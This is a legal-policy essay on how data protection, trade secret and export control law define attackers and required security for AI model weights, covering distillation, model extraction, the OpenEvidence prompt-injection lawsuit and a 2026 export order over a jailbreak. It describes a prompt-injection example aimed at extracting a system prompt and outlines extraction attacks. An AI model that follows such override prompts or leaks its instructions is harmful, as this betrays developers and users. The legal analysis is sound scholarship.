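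Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, and only authorised employees could enter the building. Its 200 engineers checked drawings out and, like the machine shops, signed confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell didn't enforce its rule that shops return theirs, so even unsuccessful bidders could keep them. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault, many of them outside the company. The trial judge ruled for DEV without a trial, holding that Rockwell had not taken reasonable precautions.

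The appeals court reversed this because a reasonable jury could find that Rockwell had done enough. Posner noted that if Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers might have had to share a single drawing, and the company might have had to do all the outside shops' work itself. "Perfect security is not optimum security," he wrote. The question was whether more precautions would have been worth their cost, and answering it usually requires a trial and people who know the industry.

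The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would suit an AI developer. Limiting access to the weights to five employees would make theft harder but slow research, and the developer could cite that delay to justify giving more people access. It could also share the weights with a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, as Rockwell did with its machine shops.

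Posner also gave two reasons for requiring precautions. The first is that precautions serve as evidence. If an owner locks its drawings away, a rival that has copies probably got them improperly, whereas a rival could have obtained loosely guarded drawings honestly. Spending on secrecy also suggests that the secret is valuable. The second reason is that an owner that has let its secret become public would receive a windfall if it could collect damages from someone who might have obtained the same information lawfully.

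### The attacker these cases imply

The attacker in both cases is a business rival, someone a rival hires, or a departing employee. The owner must take ordinary precautions against such people. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026), US courts have generally looked for confidentiality agreements, physical and digital security, need-to-know access, return of materials, staff training and labelled documents. If someone gets past these by extraordinary espionage, the owner keeps its rights and can ask a court for damages or an order against using the secret.

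This division of labour assumes that a court can reach the thief. DuPont identified the photographers within hours but still did not know who had the pictures by the time of the appeal. A court order may have no effect on a foreign intelligence service, and no order can make a copied weight file secret again. A developer could therefore satisfy trade secret law with security that would not stop the most capable attackers on RAND's scale.

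The law clearly expects an owner to plan for insiders, but a claim against the company that hires them is harder. An owner can take every sensible precaution and still have no claim against a competitor that benefits from a leak. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again. She held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

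### Improper means and reverse engineering

Under the U.S. Code, "improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by examining it), independent derivation and other lawful means. US law has long allowed reverse engineering, which ABA's *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook for lawyers, calls "uniformly accepted". The EU directive also allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess if no valid duty restricts them.

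Even the duPont court, which interpreted improper means broadly, accepted reverse engineering of a finished product. Posner suggested that the law may allow this because reverse engineering uses technical skills that society wants to encourage, and because people should be free to take apart and study what they have bought.

The distinction between reverse engineering and improper means hardly matters for weight theft, since breaking into a server or bribing an employee is plainly improper. It is decisive for attacks through a model's public interface. If querying a model to learn how it works is reverse engineering, a rival can pay for an account and learn whatever it can without liability under trade secret law. The same querying is misappropriation if it is improper, so the legal outcome can differ even when the developer's security is identical.

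Information that people can readily ascertain by proper means is not a trade secret, so its owner has no trade secret claim even against someone who stole it. If people could lawfully and easily recover a model's weights by querying it, someone who stole the weight file could argue that it contained no trade secret. That argument would be weak today, because attackers have recovered only small parts of commercial models' weights by querying them.

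### Model extraction and distillation

A developer has a fairly clear complaint about model extraction, because the attacker recovers numbers that the developer has kept secret. The dispute would mainly be about how the attacker obtained them. The attacker would argue that it used the product as any customer could and calculated the numbers from the answers, while the developer would argue that it sold only the answers, not the model.

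Distillation is harder to fit into the definition. Customers pay for a model's outputs, so it is difficult to call each output secret, and the student model has its own weights. Beck Reed Riden describes a theory that avoids these problems, in which the secret is everything the model learned, taken as a whole. The developer spent billions of dollars on that learning and chose to offer it only through controlled access. On this view, distillation looks more like extracting something the developer deliberately withheld than like taking apart a purchased product.

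But makers of ordinary products also withhold information. Coca-Cola sells its drink and keeps the recipe secret. Gershenson and Pope report that a YouTuber recently made a "chemically identical" version after a year of laboratory work, which they present as reverse engineering. Withholding the recipe does not make it improper to analyse the drink, so a developer needs a further reason to treat analysing its model's answers as improper.

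*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden discusses at length, may be the best precedent for developers. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could be improper, and compared it to aerial photography of an exposed secret. Tishler thinks a court could easily reach the same result for distillation.

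*Compulife* may not extend so easily to distillation through an API. The court reasoned that the website's owner had implicitly allowed as many lookups as a human could make, and no more. An API exists so that programs can send queries, so it is harder to argue that automation alone exceeds the permission. Distillation can also need as few as 1,000 examples, which a patient person could collect by hand. *Compulife* would be more useful against a campaign of millions of queries. If the people behind such a campaign also open accounts under false names, the developer can point to misrepresentation, which the statute lists as an improper means.

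A developer would also have difficulty proving that its model's outputs went into training. Large numbers of queries and stored outputs would not be enough, because validation, which means checking one model's answers against another's, also produces them. In court testimony in 2026, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A claim against a company that merely built on a distilled model would be harder still, because the developer would have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, where the model's abilities came from. Tishler knew of no published decision that settled whether distillation is misappropriation.

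### OpenEvidence and Trinidad

One group of cases could have answered part of this. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs that try to make a model disregard its instructions. In one example that Gershenson and Pope give, the user asked about a drug's side effects, told the model to ignore the question and then asked for its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. OpenEvidence called its system prompt one of the company's "crown jewels".

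Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case because OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or described any misappropriation. According to Perko in *Defending the Algorithm™*, Pathway also argued that prompting through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) had already reported that the trade secret claim was the part of the suit that most interested lawyers and academics.

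The court never ruled on it. Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence was suing, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit, planning to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then abandoned its trade secret claim against Doximity, according to a Taiwanese news report, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). In January 2026 the judge allowed its remaining claims, for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, to proceed along with Doximity's counterclaims. The two companies settled in October 2026, as *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports, so the contract claim ended without a judgment too.

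OpenEvidence may have dropped its trade secret claim because the claims it kept did not require it to prove that the system prompt was a trade secret or that its secrecy measures were reasonable. But companies abandon claims for many reasons, and this one might have succeeded. A ruling would have helped only partly with weights, because an attacker can extract a system prompt by tricking the model into revealing it, but can't extract billions of parameters that way.

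In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, alleged that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed while using ChatGPT. In early 2026, the Northern District of California rejected her trade secret claim in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* because she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the ideas secret. By typing them into ChatGPT, she had disclosed them to a company with no obligation of confidentiality. She objected that OpenAI's terms were unfair, but the court held that this made no difference to whether the ideas were secret.

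The ruling concerns what a user tells a model, so it does not decide whether a user may extract the model itself. Under the same principle, though, a developer that gave its weights to a contractor with no duty of confidentiality would risk losing protection, however well it guarded its own servers. Rockwell kept its secret after sharing the drawings with its machine shops because the shops had signed confidentiality agreements.

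### Whether terms of use, rate limits and monitoring are enough

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. Developers can also limit how many queries an account sends and watch for suspicious patterns. It is still unsettled whether these steps count as reasonable measures when anyone can open an account.

The argument for developers starts with duPont, which does not require an impenetrable fortress. A model that nobody could query would not be a usable product. Similarly, a company can sell a program to the public and keep its source code as a trade secret, because the code is hard to recover from the version customers receive. Gershenson and Pope note that, in addition to its terms, OpenEvidence cited encryption, training the model to resist prompt injection, employee confidentiality agreements and physical security.

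IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) suggests that when a company puts its own secrets into an AI tool, its business contract with the provider works much like a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. It adds that the contract alone is unlikely to be enough. The comparison offers some indirect support for a developer who makes a similar argument about the contracts its customers accept.

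Defendants have a good answer to each point. Pathway allegedly got in with a healthcare provider's identification number, and Gershenson and Pope expect defendants to argue that "the door was effectively unlocked" if an easily obtained number is enough to get in. Lawyers at Troutman (2025) ask whether details can still be a trade secret if the model freely provides them. It is also unclear whether breaching the terms counts as improper means, because the statute refers to breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who promises not to train a competing model may still be free to publish the outputs. Gershenson and Pope nonetheless think a court might treat such a breach as improper.

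Whether terms of service and query limits count as reasonable protection probably depends on which secret the developer claims. If it claims the weights, these measures add to the locks, encryption and staff agreements that protect the files, and a court would have good reason to find the combination reasonable. The developer can't claim the outputs themselves as secret, because it sells them to the public. It would have to argue that it is protecting the abilities behind them, which again raises the dispute over reverse engineering.

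Rate limits and monitoring should help more than terms because they create the kind of evidence Posner described. If no honest customer could have collected ten million answers within the limits, a rival that has them must have evaded the limits, and logs may record how. But limits tight enough to stop a collection of 1,000 answers would drive away ordinary customers, and *Rockwell* suggests that a court should take that loss of customers into account.

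### Whether expectations will rise

The reasonable measures test can become stricter without any change to the statute. IPWatchdog observes that when companies moved their secrets onto networked computers, they had to add passwords, firewalls, encryption and monitoring, and those that were slow to do so risked losing trade secret protection. Gershenson and Pope similarly argue that precautions that would have stopped a stagecoach robber will not look reasonable against digital pirates.

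Two practising lawyers suggest that courts may come to expect more from companies with public-facing models. Such a company might have to test its model against prompt injection and extraction, keep hidden instructions separate from what users see where it can, restrict credentials, log interactions and record how it responds when the model discloses something it shouldn't. The lawyers also worry about an arms race in which companies spend on security what they could have spent on research. They expect courts in their own region to keep relying, for now, on whether the owner imposed tangible contractual and technical limits.

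New research can also undermine a measure that once looked adequate. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. Companies that let employees use AI tools may have relied on a supplier's assurance that "models don't store data" as one of their reasonable measures. A judge who knows of the experiment may give that assurance less weight.

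No court appears to have held that a developer must do more to protect its secrets because extraction has become cheaper. According to IPWatchdog, as of April 2026 there was no known reported decision on the related question of whether information becomes "readily ascertainable" when someone can obtain it through AI queries. OpenEvidence's trade secret claim might have led to one, but the company dropped the claim before any court ruled on it.

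If a court does take up the question, cheaper extraction could lead it to require stronger measures, or to decide that what anyone can extract so easily and lawfully is no longer a secret. The duPont case gives developers some defence against having to take stronger measures, because the court did not make DuPont build the roof even though the photographers' flight was also cheap. A developer could argue that it need not prevent cheap extraction if the only effective measure would ruin its service, provided that the court also regards the extraction as wrongful.

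## How export control law defines the attacker

US export control law starts from the recipient. An export official considers what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, so the attacker is usually a named state or someone acting for one. A court deciding whether data is anonymous, or whether a company protected its secret, instead considers how much effort an outsider would need. RAND sorts states by how capable their hackers are, but a country's place on a restricted list doesn't depend on that capability.

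The main rules for commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, which contains countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia.

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export even if the company took reasonable care to prevent it, although a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. The Bulgarian revenue agency could defend itself by showing that its security was appropriate to the risk. An exporter could use the same evidence to ask for a smaller penalty, but not to excuse the export.

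### Exports that never leave the country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR), in the version current on 17 August 2026, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad is an export. The EAR also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". For example, a developer in San Francisco that shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa has exported that technology to China.

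Deemed export rules cover technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights don't fit neatly into these categories, because they are numbers that a program loads and that no programmer wrote. When BIS drew up a rule for weights in January 2025, it classed them as technology, so releasing them to a foreign employee would count as an export. If it had classed them as object code, a developer's foreign staff could have handled them inside the United States without a licence.

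A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it through an oral or written exchange. Anyone who causes a release to themselves needs the same authorisation as an exporter would. Under that wording, a foreign hacker who copies controlled weights and opens them has broken export control law as well as computer crime law, though this is unlikely to deter a Chinese intelligence officer. It is less clear whether the developer has also broken export control law. The developer would argue that the thief did the exporting, but the definitions don't settle this. Apart from the special treatment of encryption, they also don't make the answer depend on how well the developer guarded the file.

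The EAR does describe one kind of insider. One way for a company outside the United States to share lawfully held US technology with an employee from a third country, without a further licence, is to have effective procedures against diversion, get the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with people from Group D:5 countries. Nationality alone doesn't bar an employee, but the company must presume that an employee with such contacts raises a risk of diversion, unless BIS decides otherwise. It must also keep the screening records for at least five years. This is a much narrower idea of a rogue employee than the EDPB's. The screening could catch someone under pressure from a foreign government but miss someone who sells the weights to pay off a debt.

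Technology that is already public generally falls outside the EAR. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough, which makes the exclusion important for open-weight models. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine tool can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. The definition has no requirement about who does the publishing, which could become a problem if a thief posted stolen weights.

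### Encryption as a fixed bar

Under the EAR, a company that sends controlled technology abroad has not legally exported it if it encrypts the file properly (15 CFR 734.18(a)(5)). The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department applies to defence technology, contain a similar rule. eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* reproduces the ITAR rule as it stood in June 2026.

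| Condition | EAR, 15 CFR 734.18(a)(5) | ITAR, 22 CFR 120.54(a)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Unclassified technology or software | Unclassified technical data |
| Who can decrypt it | Only the sender and the intended recipient | The same, and the recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone with authorisation |
| Standard | Cryptographic modules that comply with FIPS 140-2 "or its successors", with procedures that follow current NIST guidance | The same |
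| Accepted alternative | "Equally or more effective" cryptography | Cryptography at least comparable to AES-128 |
| Place | Not intentionally stored in a Group D:5 country | Not intentionally sent to or stored in a proscribed country, and not sent from one |

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Both regulations still name version 140-2, but the phrase "or its successors" covers FIPS 140-3, which has replaced it. AES-128 is a widely used cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. An attacker who could only guess keys, at a trillion a second, would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all.

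Suppose a Californian developer whose weights were subject to the EAR wanted a backup in Ireland. It could encrypt the weight file in California with a compliant module, upload the encrypted file to an Irish data centre and keep the key. Under the EAR, this would not be an export. The data centre's staff could access the encrypted file, and a burglar could even steal it, without this counting as a release. If the developer gave the hosting company the key, the exemption would no longer apply.

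The developer would never have to consider who might want the file. The requirements are the same for a drawing of a valve as for a model that cost billions of dollars to train, whether the attacker is a teenager or a foreign intelligence service. The rule is a checklist, but its reference to successor standards keeps it from becoming outdated like the European standard with the 14.4-volt drill. The EAR also allows "equally or more effective" cryptography, which leaves some room to argue about whether a cipher qualifies, but that argument wouldn't depend on who the attacker is.

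A thief who can't break the encryption may try to get the key instead. The EAR addresses this partly by requiring good key management and partly by controlling the keys themselves. Anyone who hands over a key or password knowing that this will release controlled technology needs the same authorisation they would need to send the technology itself. An employee tricked by a hacker into revealing a password lacks that knowledge, so this provision wouldn't apply to them. The exemption for encrypted technology also covers only sending, taking and storing it. A server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which creates the copy a thief would want, so the exemption suits backups better than data centres that run the model for customers.

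An older part of the EAR comes closer to a reasonable-attacker standard. Posting controlled encryption software where people abroad can download it counts as an export unless whoever posts it takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". Deciding what is adequate seems to require a judgement about likely attackers, though for some products the regulation lists what the precautions must include. The download system must check that requests from most foreign countries don't come from a government address, such as one ending in ".mil". It must also warn users that the software is under export control and have them confirm that it isn't for a government. These checks would stop an honest foreign official at an office computer, but a dishonest one could download the software at home and falsely confirm that it isn't for a government.

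Both exemptions rely on NIST's standards and guidance, so the legal bar rises when NIST revises them. Until then, a file can meet the legal test even if somebody has an unpublished way to read it. AI systems found new cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, and the published ones mostly concern lattice cryptography, a family of public-key methods for agreeing keys and signing messages. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by an Anthropic model in July, that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that nobody had deployed. In November another Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not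 break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST also expressed confidence in its standards in the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026). Developers normally encrypt stored files with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses one secret key to lock and unlock and doesn't rely on lattices. An AES-encrypted backup is therefore no weaker than before, although a developer that sends the AES key to someone under a lattice scheme also depends on that scheme. Researchers have also made unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), and these are harder to assess. US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster switch.

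### The 2025 rule on model weights

This matters to a developer only if its weights are on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January in the last days of the Biden administration, put some model weights on the list for the first time. It created a new entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models and required a licence to send them to any destination.

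BIS worried mainly about theft and diversion to countries of concern (Group D:5 and Macau). Chinese companies had already bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and BIS argued that the risk was greater for weights because thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It saw some risk even if the recipient was an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls, so a worldwide licence requirement was a fairly natural step.

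ECCN 4E091 applied only to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Performing that many would take almost four months on 10,000 chips that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The threshold is easy to check because a developer knows how much computing it paid for, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. BIS could adjust the threshold.

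The entry covered only closed weights. BIS didn't require a licence for open weights, citing NTIA's 2024 report. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed the threshold. This exemption relies on the marginal risk argument again, and it resembles the trade secret rule that readily ascertainable information is not secret. But BIS compared the models' abilities, and two models with similar abilities can have completely different weights.

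Under the exemption, a competitor's actions could end a developer's export duties. If a Chinese laboratory published a sufficiently strong model, the control would no longer cover weaker closed American models, and their owners could send the weights abroad without a licence. That may be the right result for national security, but the owners would still have an investment to protect.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, sets out an exception that let developers in friendly countries avoid applying for a licence each time. A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive controlled weights anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. The weights had to stay in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres, whether or not BIS had approved the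 facility for anything else. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with those paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

This security duty is the closest that US export control has come to prescribing how developers guard weights, but it depended on where the weights were kept. A developer that kept the same weights in Texas and exported nothing would not have needed the exception, so its conditions would not have applied, even if the Texas building was easier to break into.

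BIS also tried to stop companies getting round the rule by training abroad. Weights produced in a foreign data centre on controlled US chips would still fall under US jurisdiction, even after someone fine-tuned them or stored them at lower precision. A cloud provider that helped a company from outside the listed countries train a covered model was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it. The provider then had to apply for a licence or tell the customer about its obligations, because otherwise the provider might be helping with a violation.

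BIS imposed no new restrictions on ordinary use of models through applications and APIs. It presented this as a benefit of the policy, since customers around the world could keep using the best American models while the weights stayed where they were.

In May 2025, the month developers were due to begin complying with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Some later accounts put the rescission earlier, such as Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which says President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office in January.

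The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule, and AGORA lists it as defunct, but BIS had not formally withdrawn all of it. On 17 August 2026, fifteen months after the announcement, BIS's regulations still contained the paragraph extending US jurisdiction to foreign-made weights under ECCN 4E091. BIS also appears not to have replaced the rule with another one on weights. A developer that ignores ECCN 4E091 is relying on the government's promise not to enforce it, and a later administration might not keep that promise.

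### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Trump administration later used export powers in a way the 2025 rule had avoided. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

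Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

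According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models or obtain them by diversion. Those users are a typical export control attacker. But the order also covered people with no suspected link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian dentist with a chatbot subscription. Data protection law would require some account of how such a user was reasonably likely to become a threat, whereas export control law let the Commerce Department restrict everyone who might be a route to the named attacker.

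Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a proposal for comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security, the likely basis was a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. But the reference to military intelligence fits a different provision, 15 CFR 744.22, which members of Congress asked about in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked for the factual basis of the finding that the risk was unacceptable. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

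The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak made Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Each side had an interest in its version, and three days after the order Rozenshtein judged that the facts were still unclear.

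Anthropic's comparison with other models is another marginal risk argument, but pointing to GPT-5.5 would not have been enough for an exemption under the 2025 rule. BIS had exempted closed models only if a better open model was available, and GPT-5.5 is closed.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether anything had been exported. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest candidate, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a query, so a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users, and it might even bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. A second theory is that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. This is arguable, since the EAR defines technology to include information needed to develop or use certain controlled items.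 However, it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters couldn't block those answers.

The broadest theory treats any use of the model from abroad as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access, which would seem largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* similarly notes that customers abroad receive access to a capability but never possess the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. The order ended before any court could rule.

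Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, again referring to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks in his announcement (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July.

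The published parts of these letters specify no security level for weights. The controversy was about people misusing a model through an ordinary account, which better security for the weight file would not prevent. Lutnick's "appropriate safeguards" might have included some protection for the weights, but the 26 June letter did not describe the "protocols and standards" that Anthropic had agreed to work on with the government. A rival developer could not have learned from the correspondence how to avoid a similar order.

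The voluntary review framework hasn't filled the gap. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration still hadn't released the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. If it contains a standard for guarding weights, most of those who would have to meet that standard can't see it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

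BIS's next major step was a rule on hardware, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting time on chips in other countries, so they got the computing power without any chip entering China. Because the new requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods that BIS can plainly control, it avoids some of the difficulty over whether using a computer remotely is an export.

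The rule could make stolen weights somewhat less useful, because a thief needs chips to run them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, though it is a better chokepoint for training than for theft. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Someone who steals a finished model skips the training and needs only enough chips to run it. The November rule limits who may use the chips but sets no security level for the weights.

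## Whether tests written for other harms carry over to model weights

Data protection, trade secret and export control law give different answers to the seven questions about attackers.

| Question | Data protection | Trade secret | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Anyone likely to get the data, possibly including staff, criminals and intelligence agencies | A rival, someone a rival hires, or a departing employee | A restricted country or someone acting for it |
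| What resources does the attacker have? | Whatever is realistic for that party, given cost, time and technology | Ordinary ones; the owner need not stop extraordinary espionage | Mostly irrelevant; the rules fix the recipient and the encryption |
| May the attacker break the law? | Under Recital 26, only if there is evidence of a concrete risk; under Article 32, yes | Yes, but the owner owes only ordinary precautions | Yes; illegal diversion is a central worry |
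| Does motive count? | The UK regulator presumes one; the EU board distrusts claims that nobody has one | Very little | The destination and the intended use stand in for it |
| Does the test move with technology? | Yes, and anonymous data can become personal again | Yes, as courts come to expect more | Mainly when an agency revises its rules or standards |
| Who must prove compliance? | The controller | The owner, if it sues | Reasonable care is no defence to a civil penalty |
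| Whose losses count? | Those of the people in the data | The owner's | The state's |

None of these laws requires zero risk. Data protection law tolerates an insignificant likelihood of identification, and trade secret law doesn't require impenetrable security. Export control is the strictest, but a company may still store a properly encrypted file abroad without proving that nobody can break the encryption.

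Data protection and trade secret law treat unlawful means differently. The test in Recital 26 of the GDPR usually excludes hacking. In trade secret law, lawful methods are a greater threat to owners than hacking, because owners can sue over hacking.

The laws also treat motive differently, which matters if a thief wants a model's abilities and has no interest in the people whose details the model memorised. A British case makes it harder to dismiss such a thief. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes a cyberattack on the retailer DSG in which intruders collected details of more than 5.6 million payment cards over about nine months, in most cases only the number and expiry date. DSG argued that it had no duty to guard these details against thieves who couldn't tell whose they were. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal disagreed, because the details were personal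 data in DSG's hands. The court was applying an older statute, the Data Protection Act 1998, but its reasoning would also seem to cover weights that contain personal data.

None of the three areas of law deals well with hostile states. The EU board lists foreign intelligence agencies but leaves controllers to argue whether one is a likely attacker. Trade secret law relies on lawsuits, which such an agency can ignore. Export control law is mainly about hostile states but has few rules on how well a developer must guard a file against them.

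### The case for borrowing

The case for borrowing these tests rests mostly on data protection and trade secret law, since export control relies on fixed requirements and lists of countries. Courts and regulators already have experience judging whether security is adequate. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, points out that data breach victims often sue for negligence, citing missing firewalls, known but unpatched vulnerabilities, or poor encryption. A judge would need expert help to assess a developer's defences, but much of the evidence would be familiar.

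These tests also require more security for more valuable models. A student who trains a small model needn't hire guards, but a password alone isn't an adequate defense for a company whose model is worth billions. The tests can become stricter without new legislation, as trade secret law did when companies moved their secrets onto networked computers. The Commerce Department, by contrast, abandoned its rule on model weights after four months.

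### Whose losses count

One objection is that these laws protect the wrong interests. The trade secret calculation leaves out harm to a stranger from a cyberattack that used stolen weights, and the data protection calculation includes it only by a strained argument. This is a serious omission. A post for the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice about it.

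The American law of negligence shows how much the omission matters. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide who should pay for a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours and had no excuse. Had he been aboard he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept her afloat with their pumps. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

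*B* < *P* × *L*

The formula treats the precaution as if it removed the danger completely. No security measure does that for weights, so it makes more sense to multiply the loss by how much the measure reduces its probability. Feldman and Kim similarly argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one modern economists use under his name.

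In an invented example, a developer can spend $50 million on a measure that cuts the chance of weight theft by 5 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the measure prevents an expected loss of $25 million, which is half its cost, so it fails the test. If a theft would cost society $20 billion, the same measure, against the same thief and at the same odds, prevents an expected loss of $1 billion and passes easily.

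The $20 billion has to be an average over all thefts, including those where the thief causes no disaster. If only one theft in twenty led to harm on that scale, the expected loss to society would be $1 billion, and the measure would just break even. People who disagree about how often stolen models would cause disasters will therefore disagree about the security a developer owes, even if they agree about everything else.

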